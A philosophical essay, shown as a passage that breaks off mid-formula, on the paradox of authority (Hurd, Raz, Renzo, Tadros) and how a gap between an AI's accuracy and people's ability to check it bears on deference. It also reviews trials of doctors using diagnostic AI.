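# The Paradox of Authority When AI Judgment Outstrips Human Checking

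## The paradox of authority and what a capability gap changes

The paradox of authority is a problem in legal and political philosophy about whether it can ever make sense to do something because somebody said to do it, as parents, judges, officers and legislators expect people to. If the thing was worth doing anyway, the order seems irrelevant, and if it was not, the order seems a poor reason to do it. The anarchist William Godwin worked out a version of the problem in the late eighteenth century, and the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff made it popular again in the 1960s. Both wanted to show that no state has a right to obedience. The legal philosophers Joseph Raz and Heidi Hurd have since debated another version, about whether a rational person can obey at all. Advanced AI raises a hard case for that debate, in which the AI's recommendations are right more often than its users' own judgments,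 but the users may be unable to find its mistakes.

### Advice, requests and commands

Heidi Hurd's *Challenging Authority* (1991) starts from a driver waiting at a red light on a deserted boulevard at two in the morning, on a clear night. Hurd asks why the driver doesn't treat the light as bad advice or an ill-conceived request and go home. She answers that drivers treat a red light as a command, so she needs to explain what a command is and how it differs from advice and requests.

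Advice gives the hearer a reason to believe something. Suppose a person who knows the weather tells a friend to take an umbrella. The friend's reasons for taking one existed before anybody spoke: rain is coming, and an umbrella keeps it off. The advice adds no new reasons, but makes it more probable, from the friend's standpoint, that the existing ones hold. Hurd says that such a speaker, like any expert adviser, has theoretical authority, which means that the speaker's word is good evidence about what is true or what the hearer ought to do. Hurd allows that ignoring good advice may well be irrational. In this case the rain would make it so, and the advice would not oblige the friend to do anything.

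A request works differently, because it can add a reason to act without telling the listener anything new. When someone asks a friend for help, the friend may already know about the need, but the fact that they were asked is one more reason to help. Philosophers call this reason content-independent because it comes from the request itself, whatever was requested. If the same person had asked for the opposite, that would have been a reason too. Other reasons can still outweigh it.

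Hurd's example of a command is a mother who tells her son to take his umbrella. The boy feels silly carrying it. If he weighed his embarrassment against his mother's wishes and left the umbrella at home, he would be treating her order as a request, which is not what she intended. "Because I told you to" is supposed to be enough reason by itself to take the umbrella, and also a reason not to act on his embarrassment. Raz calls the second kind an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. A person with practical authority can give someone a reason to act, and exclude some of the contrary reasons, by telling them to act. A directive is an utterance that claims this power, such as an order or a legal rule.

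The three readings imply different behavior at the red light. If the light is advice, it is evidence that crossing is dangerous, but the driver has far better evidence through the windshield and so goes. If it is a request from the city, it is one reason to wait, which a tired driver might reasonably find outweighed. Only the command reading explains why the driver stays and would feel a little guilty about leaving. Hurd sees the same structure in a lawsuit, where the losing defendant must treat the court's judgment as a reason to pay and must also stop acting on all the arguments against paying that he made at trial.

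Hurd's example separates commands from advice so cleanly because the night is clear and the driver can check for traffic. In thick fog, the light would be the driver's best evidence about traffic on the other road, so a driver who treated it as mere advice would also wait. An observer could not tell that driver from one who treated the light as a command.

### Redundant when right, powerless when wrong

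The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro states the paradox compactly in *Autoridad* (2013), the Spanish translation of his essay "Authority". As he puts the anarchists' challenge, authorities that are wrong cannot have the power to bind anyone, and authorities that are right have a power to bind that is pointless. The general argument he gives for this is that the balance of reasons either supports the act a directive requires or does not. If it does, people should perform the act for those reasons, and the directive is irrelevant. If it does not, they should not perform the act, and the directive cannot change that. Directives therefore never supply a reason for anything.

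Shapiro points out that the argument works whatever standard determines which reasons count. If the standard is morality, the conclusion is that every directive either makes no moral difference or is morally harmful.

Hurd reached the same conclusion by a longer argument in 1991. She returned to the subject in *The Indefensibility of Practical Authority* (1999), a chapter of her book *Moral Combat*, where she argues against the theory that the law outranks morality when they conflict. This report uses "Hurd's dilemma" for the claims that a directive is redundant when it is right and cannot bind when it is wrong, so obeying it as a directive is never rational.

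The 1991 argument begins by claiming that exclusion spreads from some reasons to others. If the mother's order bars the boy from acting on his reasons against carrying the umbrella, he has no practical use for thinking about them further. Dwelling on them may even be risky, because people cannot simply choose which of the reasons in front of them will move them. Once the reasons against are gone, he needs only one reason in favor, and the order supplies it. His other reasons for taking the umbrella, such as staying dry, then have no practical use either, so he is left with only the fact that his mother gave an order.

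Can that bare fact make an act rational? Hurd's case that it cannot takes nine steps, of which these are the core:

1. Suppose an act is rational solely because someone commanded it. Then any act that anyone commands is rational, including standing on one's head, quitting one's job or flying a kamikaze mission.
2. Nobody can accept that, so the supposition is false.
3. What makes an act rational must therefore be some other requirement that the act meets.
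4. But then the sheer fact of the command cannot justify the act, and a person who acts on that fact alone acts irrationally.

She compares it to an old puzzle in theology. If an act is right merely because God commands it, then any atrocity would be right if God commanded it. If God commands it because it is right, then its rightness comes from somewhere other than God. Replacing God with a legislature and rightness with rationality gives the two halves of the short form. An act that meets the further requirement was already rational without the command, and a command can't make an act rational if it fails that requirement.

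The move from the second step of this argument to the third assumes that a command either makes an act rational by itself or contributes nothing. Hurd states this assumption in a footnote, as a suppressed premise. A defender of authority will want a middle position, in which the command makes the act rational given certain facts about the person who issued it.

Hurd thinks laws can still have value. In her view, a statute that requires written contracts can be evidence that there are good reasons to put contracts in writing, such as preventing fraud and keeping a clear record of what the parties meant. She thinks that if laws have any authority, it is theoretical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites her for this position, on which political authorities are at most reliable guides to duties people already have.

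Wolff's version of the paradox is about autonomy. He held that people have a duty to decide moral questions for themselves, so a person who does something because another commands it fails in that duty. This is true even when the command is correct, and whether or not anyone could have spotted a mistake in it. Hurd thinks Wolff's problem ultimately reduces to her own. Shapiro keeps the two problems separate because someone who sincerely believes there is a conclusive reason to obey can be rational in obeying without being autonomous.

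### Raz's reply

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz considers how subjecting one's will to another's might be justified. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities earn their standing by helping people do what they already had reason to do. It consists of three theses. All three can be illustrated with an example that the blog Philosophical Disquisitions uses in *Joseph Raz* (2013), in which two farmers who cannot agree on how to divide some land go to an arbitrator.

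Under the dependence thesis, the arbitrator should base the decision on reasons that already apply to the farmers, in this case whatever makes a division of the land fair. An arbitrator who awarded the larger share to the better singer would violate the thesis.

Under the normal justification thesis, an authority normally has authority over people who would follow their own reasons better by following its directives than by judging alone. So if the arbitrator's rulings come closer to a fair division than the farmers get by arguing, the arbitrator has authority over them on this matter. The same arbitrator may have no authority on other matters or over other people. In an example from Raz that Hurd quotes, someone with wide and reliable knowledge of cars may have no reason to accept the government's authority on whether his own car is fit for the road, though his neighbor does.

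Under the pre-emption thesis, the farmers are not supposed to add the ruling to their earlier reasons and weigh them all again. Raz writes that the decision "is also meant to replace the reasons on which it depends," in a passage quoted by the legal philosopher Kenneth Himma in *Just cause you're smarter than me*. If the arbitrator tells the farmers only to divide the land fairly, they are back in their quarrel, so the ruling has to be something they can carry out without first settling what is fair, such as "divide it midway between the boundary fences".

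Together the theses answer both halves of the dilemma. A correct ruling is useful to the farmers because they would often have missed it by themselves. An incorrect ruling can still bind them because the arbitrator's general record justifies obedience, and the farmers lose the benefit of that record if they decide for themselves whether to accept each ruling. Suppose the arbitrator settles a hundred disputes over which of two farms owns a strip of land and gets 95 right, while the farmers would get 70 right by themselves. If they accept every ruling, they get 95 right. If they accept only the rulings they already agree with, they are acting on their own judgment every time and get 70 right.

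Raz changes the supposition at the start of Hurd's numbered steps. He says only that an act is rational because a legitimate authority commanded it, so a kamikaze mission is no longer rational on just anybody's order. Hurd rejects this reply, arguing that nobody can know an authority is legitimate without continuing to weigh the reasons its commands are supposed to displace.

Hurd has a separate objection to the idea of an exclusionary reason. Raz and his fellow philosopher Leslie Green illustrate the idea with a person who, after an exhausting day, has to decide by midnight on a risky business offer. The offer looks good on the reasons as they seem that evening, but the person is too tired to trust any conclusion and turns it down. Raz and Green take the tiredness to be a reason for not acting on those reasons. Hurd replies that tiredness is only evidence that the person has missed something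 or weighed something badly, and that there are ordinary reasons against the deal which a rested mind would see. On her account, the person has not excluded any reasons, but has learned something about how reliable their own judgment is.

If doubt about one's own judgment is always just evidence, then someone who defers to a better judge is treating that judge as an adviser, even if it looks like obedience. Raz's arbitrator would then have only theoretical authority. More examples may not settle the dispute, since each side can redescribe the other's. Hurd concedes that promises look like a clearer case of exclusion, but she doubts that they help Raz, because anyone puzzled that one should obey a law against the balance of reasons will be just as puzzled that one should keep a promise against it.

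### Two gaps

In the farmers' case, the stronger judge is right 95 percent of the time and the weaker one 70 percent. This difference, here 25 points, is the accuracy gap, and the normal justification thesis depends on it.

The accuracy figures don't show whether the farmers can tell which five rulings are wrong. If they can tell perfectly, they should override those five, acting on their own judgment against the ruling, and they will get all hundred disputes right. If they have no idea and override ten rulings on a hunch, those ten will include on average half a mistake and nine and a half correct rulings, so the farmers drop from 95 right to 86. With yes-or-no questions, overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides land on mistakes. The checking gap is how far the weaker judge is from being able to tell the stronger judge's right answers from its wrong ones. The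 accuracy gap is 25 points in both scenarios, but the checking gap is zero in the first and as wide as it can be in the second.

Real examples of one gap without the other are easy to find. A person with pencil and paper will probably never find the two prime factors of a twenty-digit number, while a computer finds them almost at once. The accuracy gap is very large, yet the person can check the computer's answer in a few minutes by multiplying. The reverse can happen when a publisher and a keen reader both guess which of two new novels will still be in print in fifty years. The publisher may be only a little better at this, but neither of them can tell today whether the publisher's guess is wrong.

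The capability gap combines the accuracy gap and the checking gap, and there is no reason to expect the two to grow at the same rate. A stronger AI system might greatly widen the accuracy gap on problems whose answers people can test, while leaving the checking gap about the same. On other problems, both might widen.

A wide checking gap both helps and hurts Raz's side of the argument with Hurd. His case for accepting the arbitrator's rulings wholesale is strongest when the farmers' overrides are no better than hunches, because farmers who could pick out the mistakes would do better to override those rulings and would not need pre-emption. But farmers who cannot tell right rulings from wrong ones may also struggle to establish that the arbitrator's record is good. They need to know how wide the accuracy gap is, and the checking gap may prevent them from finding out.

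### Two questions

The short form of the paradox sorts directives into right ones and wrong ones. Shapiro's general argument sorts them by whether the balance of reasons in fact supports the act, whatever anybody knows about it. On that reading, a checking gap changes nothing, since a wrong directive is just as wrong when no one can detect the error. But Hurd frames the paradox around the principle that one should act on the balance of the reasons one is aware of. Someone who cannot tell which directives are wrong cannot follow the instruction to disregard the wrong ones. Suppose a person has good grounds for thinking that a source of directives is right more often than she is, but cannot tell whether a particular directive is mistaken. Does Hurd's dilemma still show that she would be irrational to obey it?

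The other question is about the widest possible accuracy gap. If a source is almost perfectly reliable and its users know this, is there still any case, however rare, in which someone who obeys it and someone who takes its advice ought to act differently, or is the difference between them only a matter of words? Hurd's driver showed the difference between a command and advice by waiting when the evidence favored going. But the word of a source that is almost never wrong is itself evidence, and it would nearly always outweigh whatever the hearer had against it. A person who took its word as advice would therefore almost always do what an obedient person does. Hurd herself discusses advice so far beyond the hearer's power to contest that it seems to demand surrender.

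## The calculator that fails only on hard sums

Hurd's objection to Raz was that nobody can know an authority is legitimate without continuing to weigh the reasons its commands claim to displace. Starting from Raz's own normal justification thesis, Hurd argues that to know whether she does better by obeying a legislature than by judging alone, a citizen has to work out what the reasons support each time a law applies, and compare her answers with the legislature's over the long run. But a practical authority claims the power to stop her from acting on her own weighing of the reasons, and so, Hurd thinks, from doing the weighing at all. On Hurd's account, then, the citizen cannot both obey the legislature and do the checking that would show it to be legitimate.

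### Clear mistakes and great mistakes

Raz answers this kind of objection in his 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom*, and Hurd sets out the answer in a footnote before attacking it. Suppose someone adds thirty numbers, only one of which contains a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number. A reader can see that the total is wrong without adding anything, although the error may be tiny. Raz calls this a clear mistake. A slip in the middle of the column could also put the total off by several thousand, which is a great mistake but not a clear one, because a reader may discover it only by adding all thirty numbers again.

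Raz argues that people can spot a clear mistake without going through the reasoning behind the result. So even if an authority loses its power to bind when it makes clear mistakes, its subjects can watch for them without weighing the reasons again. Mistakes that only a full recalculation would reveal do not affect its legitimacy, however large they are. Hurd takes Raz to accept that clear mistakes defeat legitimacy. The book chapter *Lack of Authority* presents him as disinclined to accept even that, but his reply to Hurd works on either reading.

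How many mistakes count as clear depends on who is checking. A bookkeeper who knows how to cast out nines can check a sum of whole numbers by comparing the remainders that the numbers and their total leave when divided by nine, which takes only some adding of digits. This test catches an error of 4,000 but misses an error of 4,500, because 4,500 is a multiple of nine. A colleague who doesn't know the method would miss both errors.

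Hurd replies with the example of a calculator that goes wrong only on long computations with large figures. It makes these mistakes constantly, but they are hard to see. Someone who judged it by easy sums would think it excellent, and would wrongly trust it on the hard sums she needs it for. Hurd thinks governments can fail in the same way. If a government's laws consistently miss the right reasons in ways that are hard to see, it is not a legitimate authority on Raz's own view, and its subjects can find this out only by weighing the reasons again.

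Hurd also rules out a trial period, in which a citizen would compare their own judgments with the government's for a few years and, if the government did better, stop comparing and obey. She says the comparison has to last as long as the government claims authority, because whether obeying is rational depends on whether the government is legitimate now. This seems right as far as it goes, since a calculator that worked in January may develop a fault in July, and legislatures change their members.

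But Hurd also concludes that complying is rational only if what the authority wants matches the balance of reasons, and that citizens have to verify this for each decision. This doesn't follow from Raz's thesis, under which the farmers' arbitrator keeps his authority even in the few disputes he gets wrong, because of his overall record. People still have to check authorities, but they can estimate an authority's record without inspecting every decision.

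Hurd's step from "don't act on these reasons" to "don't consider them" has a further difficulty. She acknowledges that Raz expressly allows people to think about the merits of what an authority requires, but argues that such thinking becomes pointless or risky for someone who isn't allowed to act on the results. Yet it isn't pointless if subjects need it to tell whether the authority is legitimate. A bookkeeper can add a long column again to test the calculator and still pay the amount on its display. She runs some risk of paying her own figure instead, but that is a reason for her to be disciplined and doesn't show that testing and obeying are incompatible.

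### A mistake that nobody can see

Suppose the bookkeeper has to pay a supplier the total of thirty invoices. She adds badly. Her manager, who adds much better, orders her to pay $48,317, and she cannot tell whether the figure is right.

If the order is right, then according to one half of Hurd's dilemma it is redundant, because the bookkeeper ought to pay $48,317 anyway. But the order did change what she did, since she would have paid some other amount without it. A note from an outside auditor giving the same figure purely as information would have made the same difference. So the checking gap explains why she needs somebody else's answer, but not why that answer has to come as a command.

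The legal philosopher Victor Tadros makes a similar objection in his book *To Do, To Die, To Reason Why*, which attacks the authority that military and political superiors claim. He argues that there is enough reason to give a superior the power to make an act obligatory only if there is already enough reason for the act to be obligatory without an order. Authority is therefore either unjustified or redundant. Tadros allows that orders can create duties indirectly. Suppose a captain orders a private to jump into the sea, and the shout startles a child on the shore, who falls in. The private may now have a duty to jump in to save the child, but only because the order changed the facts. Tadros does not count this as an exercise of authority. He says the same about orders that change what a subordinate has reason to believe, such as the manager's order to the bookkeeper. A wider checking gap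 makes such orders more useful, but on his account it doesn't make them more authoritative.

A defender of authority can deny Tadros's premise. There may be good reason to let a manager assign the night shift even though no particular worker has a duty to take it until the manager names one. Massimo Renzo makes a related point in *Fighting Unjust Wars* (2025). People may know that they must stop depleting a fishery or dumping industrial waste, yet there may be no particular scheme they ought to follow until somebody chooses one. An imperfect scheme that everyone follows often works better than a superior one that only some follow. Tadros had argued that a machine, which is not an authority, could solve such problems by issuing random instructions, as long as everyone agreed to follow them. Renzo replies that people who have already agreed to follow the machine no longer have a coordination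 problem. The hard cases are those where people disagree about what to follow.

This seems to me the better side of the argument, but it has little to do with the checking gap, because even drivers who understand traffic perfectly need somebody to decide which side of the road to use.

Another argument for commands does depend on people's limited judgment. Hurd reports it from the legal theorist Larry Alexander, who agrees with her that the law has at most theoretical authority. If citizens took laws as advice, they would sometimes disagree with them and ignore them. Where the citizens' errors would be worse than the law's, they have reason to want institutions that demand compliance and punish refusal, even when it is justified. Hurd admires this argument but thinks it concerns how the law should guide people and leaves open what authority the law has. The argument gives the bookkeeper's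 employer a reason to forbid her to change totals on a hunch, but it doesn't show that the prohibition gives her a new kind of reason, especially if she already knows how bad her hunches are.

Suppose the manager's figure is wrong, and the invoices add up to $43,817. Whether the bookkeeper ought to pay $48,317 depends on what "ought" means. In the fact-relative sense, what people ought to do depends on the facts, whether or not anyone knows them, so she ought to pay $43,817. In the evidence-relative sense, it depends on what their evidence supports, so she ought to pay $48,317, since she has no better figure. If Hurd's dilemma is about facts, the checking gap doesn't change this half of it, and at most gives the bookkeeper an excuse for paying the wrong amount.

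If the dilemma is about evidence, the gap matters a great deal, because the bookkeeper would be foolish to ignore the best figure available. Hurd can accept this, since she allows that ignoring good advice may be irrational. On this evidence-relative reading, the manager's order counts only as evidence about the invoices, and an equally reliable remark from anyone else would count just as much. So it is rational for the bookkeeper to do what the order says, but not to do it because it is an order.

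### Mistaken orders that bind

In *Political Authority and Unjust Wars* (2018), Renzo argues that even mistaken orders can create a duty to obey because they are orders. If a legitimate state acting in good faith orders soldiers to fight a war that is in fact unjust, he says, they acquire a pro tanto duty to fight, meaning a real duty that a weightier one can override. Their weightier duty not to contribute to the unjustified killing of innocent people overrides it under certain conditions.

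Raz would have the soldiers exclude from their decision the reasons that the state was meant to consider. Renzo says that the order only creates a presumption in favor of excluding those reasons. The presumption lapses when a soldier is justified in believing, and sufficiently confident, that the state has made a mistake. He must then weigh the order against the killing, and will normally have to refuse. Otherwise, he must not weigh them and still has a duty to obey.

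Renzo applies the same model to Hurd's red light. A driver on a deserted road with perfect visibility easily meets the threshold, so other considerations can override the duty to stop, although stopping remains the default. In fog, the driver could not meet the threshold and would have to wait.

Renzo insists that the soldier's justification is wholly fact-relative, although his theory has an evidence threshold and his critic Christopher Kutz read it as a hybrid of the fact-relative and evidence-relative senses of "ought". He compares the soldier to a judge who knows that a defendant is guilty but has to acquit because the court threw out the crucial evidence on procedural grounds. The judge's justification is the fact that correct procedure requires acquittal. In the same way, the evidence determines which reasons a soldier may weigh, but the reasons themselves are facts, and one of them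 is that a legitimate state gave the order. Hurd's nine-step argument left out this kind of middle position, in which a command gives a reason because of facts about who issued it.

A rival view is that an authority acts outside its jurisdiction when it gives an order it isn't permitted to give, so the order creates no duty, however honest the mistake. Renzo answers a closely related view, Thomas Christiano's claim that a state has no authority to wage unjustified war and so cannot impose a duty to take part. If orders bound only when they were correct, Renzo says, people would have to settle whether an order was correct before they knew whether it bound them, and authorities would be pointless.

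That shows people couldn't use the rival rule as a guide, but I don't think it shows the rule is false. A forged banknote is not money, even if nobody who handles it can tell, and shopkeepers still have good reason to accept notes that look genuine. Likewise, a mistaken order could have no force even though its recipient has good reason to act as if it did.

The philosopher David Estlund objects that Renzo's theory gives the severity of a wrong no independent weight. A soldier whose doubts fall just short of the threshold would have to obey even if obeying would help bring about the collapse of civilization and disobeying would do little harm. Renzo points out that the war a soldier half suspects of being unjust may be the one that prevents the collapse, and a state cannot prevent it if every serious doubt cancels the duty to fight. He does take severity into account when he requires people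 to scrutinize an order if they have reason to suspect bias or error that could lead to grave injustice. The scrutiny should increase with the likelihood and seriousness of the mistake.

A wide checking gap makes this safeguard much less useful. People who scrutinize an order and cannot find its mistakes will stay below the threshold, so they will still have a duty to obey, however honestly they test the order. Under Renzo's theory, directives then bind most firmly the people who are least able to catch an error. That may be the right result if the source really is legitimate, as Renzo assumes. His theory therefore depends almost entirely on establishing legitimacy in some way other than by finding mistakes, and Hurd denies that anyone can do this.

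### What the gap does to the evidence

In his 2006 essay, Raz adds a knowability condition, under which someone can be an authority only if the people subject to them can know that they meet the conditions of legitimacy. Those conditions are the normal justification thesis and the independence condition, which says that on a given matter it is better to get things right than to decide for oneself. Without trustworthy beliefs that an authority meets these conditions, Raz writes, "one's belief in its authority is haphazard". Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, takes the knowability condition to mean that subjects must be able to find out by reasonable inquiry.

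The checking gap directly threatens this condition, and the severity of the threat depends on what the subjects can check. Hurd's calculator is simple enough to show this with numbers.

Suppose the bookkeeper thinks the calculator is either always right, or always right on short sums and wrong on 40 percent of long ones. Each time she checks a sum, she should multiply the odds that the calculator is always right by the probability of the check's result if the calculator is always right, divided by the probability of that result if it fails on long sums.

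A correct short sum has a probability of 1 whether or not the calculator is reliable throughout, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, even after a thousand such sums. This is Hurd's point in numerical form. A correct long sum has a probability of 1 if the calculator is reliable throughout and 0.6 if it isn't, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67. Ten correct long sums in a row multiply the odds by (1 ÷ 0.6)^10, or about 165. If the bookkeeper began at even odds, she should now be more than 99 percent confident that the calculator is reliable throughout. If she began at a hundred to one against, she should be about 62 percent confident.

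So if she can check some long sums, she can pick ten at random from a thousand and rely on the calculator for the other 990. She can also deal with Hurd's worry about trial periods by spreading the checks over the year. If the calculator starts getting 40 percent of long sums wrong in July, the chance that it will pass the next five random checks is below 8 percent.

How many checks the bookkeeper needs depends on which fault she is trying to rule out. The calculator in Hurd's footnote gets hard sums wrong systematically. If that means every time, one correct long sum rules out the fault. A calculator that gets only 5 percent of long sums wrong is much harder to tell from a perfect one, and she would need about a hundred correct results to raise the odds by the same factor of 165. This may not matter for Raz's purposes, because if she gets 70 percent of long sums right herself, she does better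 with a calculator that gets 95 percent right. It would matter if the rare errors were disastrous, since the seriousness of the mistakes surely bears on whether the normal justification thesis is satisfied.

All of this assumes that she can check a long sum with certainty. Suppose instead that her own additions are sometimes wrong, that her mistakes are independent of the calculator's, and that two wrong totals never agree. When her total differs from the calculator's, she can't be sure whose mistake it is. The table gives the results of ten checks on long sums when the calculator is always right and she makes the expected number of mistakes.

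| Her accuracy on long sums | Checks that agree, out of ten | Factor by which the odds rise |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | about 165 |
| 70% | 7 | about 5 |
| 10% | 1 | about 1.1 |

Her checks provide gradually weaker evidence as her ability declines. If she got 70 percent of long sums right, she could make up for her errors by checking more sums. At 10 percent she would need hundreds of checks to become confident, and if she never gets a long sum right, no number of checks will help.

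She could also go wrong by checking only the long sums she finds manageable, such as those with many round numbers. The calculator might be reliable on those and fail on the rest, so her checks would not change the odds, just as the short sums did not. Sampling therefore answers Hurd only if the checked cases are a fair sample of the hard ones. When people can check only a special kind of case, they need another reason to think that success carries over to the others. Researchers have begun to study that question in experiments where weaker judges oversee stronger AI systems.

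### Acting as if

If the bookkeeper cannot check any long sums, she stays at even odds on whether the calculator is reliable throughout. If it is, it gets all long sums right, and if it isn't, it gets 60 percent right, so she can expect it to be right 80 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for her own work. She should use it as long as she thinks there is more than a 25 percent chance that it is reliable throughout.

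But she doesn't know that the calculator meets the normal justification thesis. There is an even chance that it gets only 60 percent right and would make her worse off, so by Raz's knowability condition it cannot have authority over her. She can still rationally accept its totals as advice, because she has weighed the odds and decided that they are the best evidence she has. She also shouldn't override a particular total on a hunch, but the unreliability of her hunches explains that without an exclusionary reason.

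Placani draws a similar line between belief and acceptance, and argues that it creates a problem for Raz even when people know that his conditions hold. Raz himself uses the distinction. Someone accepts a proposition when they act on the assumption that it is true because they believe there is sufficient reason to do so, and they can do this without believing the proposition. In Placani's example, the board of a yacht club bans inflatable water toys from the marina, and a member would follow her own reasons better by treating the board's rules as binding. Placani says that this gives the member a reason to act as if the board were a legitimate authority, but no reason to believe that it is one. The normal justification thesis therefore supports only acceptance, while the knowability condition requires belief.

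Drawing on the philosopher Ulrike Heuer, she also argues that a false belief can explain why a person acted, and sometimes excuse the act, but cannot justify it. So a member who obeys an illegitimate board may have no justification for doing so, even if she has good reason to think the board is legitimate.

Raz can fairly reply that, on his theory, a legitimate authority is in the normal case simply one that meets the two conditions. Someone who reliably believes that the board meets them therefore already believes what she needs to, and Placani's gap exists only if legitimacy requires something more. Placani notes that Raz sometimes allows for further moral considerations, but that supports a narrower objection than the one she makes.

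Placani's distinction fits the bookkeeper better than the yacht club. The bookkeeper acts as if the calculator were reliable because the odds favor it, without believing that it is, and her only problem is a lack of evidence. Placani also raises the problem that "right reason" can be vague. An invoice total is either right or wrong, but there may be no definite answer to whether a law has helped someone to act on her reasons, and then sampling gives her nothing to compare the law with.

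### How Hurd chooses an adviser

Hurd's theory has its own version of the knowability problem. If laws are at best good advice, people need a way to tell who gives good advice, but they seem to need expertise to recognize an expert. Hurd compares this to the puzzle of how to look up a word in a dictionary without already knowing its spelling.

She answers that people can identify a theoretical authority by motivation and capacity. The adviser must be properly motivated to judge the relevant reasons and have better resources for judging them than the person taking the advice. On moral questions, these resources include extensive means of fact-finding, enough time for deliberation and debate, and the ability to see what one decision implies for others. Institutions can sometimes make up for poor motives. In an adversarial trial, for example, self-interested parties may together produce roughly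 the result an honest inquirer would have reached. Hurd stresses that one can specify such conditions without judging the merits of the advice, just as one can describe the conditions for good scientific research without being able to do any.

It is hard to see why the same method wouldn't work for practical authority. If a citizen can know that a legislature is better motivated and better equipped than she is, without weighing the reasons for its laws, then she can have good grounds for thinking that she would do better by following it, which is what the normal justification thesis requires. Hurd's continual-checking argument against Raz depends on the claim that a citizen can establish legitimacy only by weighing the reasons herself, but Hurd has to give up that claim to rescue her own view.

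Hurd could say that choosing an adviser is less risky than choosing a commander. Someone who takes advice can still weigh it against her other evidence, so if she has chosen badly she may catch the error in a particular case, while someone who obeys has given up that protection. This matters when the hearer has useful evidence of her own. But the bookkeeper can't tell a wrong total from a right one, so being free to disagree with the calculator doesn't protect her. The wider the checking gap, the less Hurd can justify asking for stronger proof from a commander than from an adviser.

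She could also say that motivation and capacity only show that someone's word is good evidence, and that good evidence never excludes reasons. But that is the argument she made about the tired person and the business offer. If it is sound, it defeats Raz whether or not anyone can check an authority's record, and she doesn't need the continual-checking argument.

It is also unclear whether her method solves the problem for advisers. A legislature may have a large staff, plenty of time and good intentions, and still be consistently wrong about one difficult kind of question. People learned which conditions make for good research partly by seeing which results held up later. If nobody can ever see which answers hold up, credentials are poor evidence that an adviser gets the difficult questions right, much as correct short sums are poor evidence that a calculator gets hard ones right.

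Credentials are better evidence of reliability when they include knowledge of how the source works. If the bookkeeper learns that the calculator adds column by column, using the same steps for thirty numbers as for three, then a fault that affects only long sums becomes unlikely before she has checked anything. Correct answers to short sums are then evidence that it will get long ones right, because they show that the steps work. She can infer this only because she understands addition well enough to see that the steps are the same. A patient who reads her doctor's qualifications doesn't have that kind of knowledge of how the doctor reached a diagnosis, and a person who consults a trained AI system usually doesn't have it either.

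## Doctors who overrule diagnostic AI

A doctor rarely knows how an AI system reached a diagnosis, but researchers can test both on old cases that experts have settled. This makes medicine a good field for measuring how much accuracy people lose by keeping to their own judgment when an AI's is better. The doctors in the studies described here were all free to ignore the AI's advice.

### Two results from 2024

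*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial from late 2023 that randomly assigned 50 American physicians to two groups. Both could use ordinary resources such as Google, and one could also use GPT-4, a large language model made by OpenAI. Each physician worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the candidate diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92 percent.

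The doctors had a chat window rather than a finished diagnosis, and some may never have asked the question that would have drawn out GPT-4's best answer. The trial therefore does not establish that they overruled better advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test any of the proposed explanations, which include poor prompting and the dismissal of correct suggestions.

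*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, on tasks in medicine and many other fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by roughly 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. When the human was better than the AI, the combination beat the human alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. The human had the final say in more than 95 percent of these systems.

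### Trials since then

Later trials have mostly found that AI helps doctors, but doctors still tend to score lower than the AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) customized GPT-4 to write its own assessment of a case, compare it with the doctor's, and comment on where they differed. They randomly assigned 70 American physicians either to see the AI's assessment first or to answer first and then see it. Those who answered first scored 75 percent before seeing the AI's assessment and 82 percent afterwards. Those who saw it first scored 85 percent. The paper gives the AI's own score as 90 percent in the abstract and 87 percent in the results. Everett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the AI and the assisted doctors, but graded only 30 of the AI's answers.

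In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) used harder cases and a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5. They randomized 97 clinicians, three quarters of them kidney specialists, and collected 556 answers. An answer was correct if the clinician's top three diagnoses included the right one. Clinicians in the AI group first answered alone, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answer.

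| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, 70 physicians | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% or 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, 97 clinicians | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The first two trials used a reasoning score and the third a share of correct answers, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.

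The kidney trial shows more clearly how clinicians responded to good advice, because they could see GPT-5's suggestion. In 178 answers, the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The clinician switched to a correct answer in 85 of these and stayed wrong in the other 93, just over half. Of the 69 answers that were correct from the start, only one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion.

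Training doctors to use AI may help. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a randomized trial in which doctors who had learned to use a language model scored 27.5 percentage points higher with it than colleagues who used conventional resources. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors using it. Some newer trials have found no gain in accuracy. In a randomized trial covered by MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), a system that European regulators have cleared for diagnosis made doctors faster but no more accurate.

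### When overruling pays

A simple model shows when a doctor should overrule. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. Suppose that both answers are equally likely beforehand and that the doctor's errors are independent of the AI's. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right and *c* the probability that the doctor is right. They disagree when the AI is right and the doctor wrong, which has probability a(1 − c), or when the doctor is right and the AI wrong, which has probability c(1 − a). When they disagree, then, the AI is right with probability

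a(1 − c) / [a(1 − c) + c(1 − a)]

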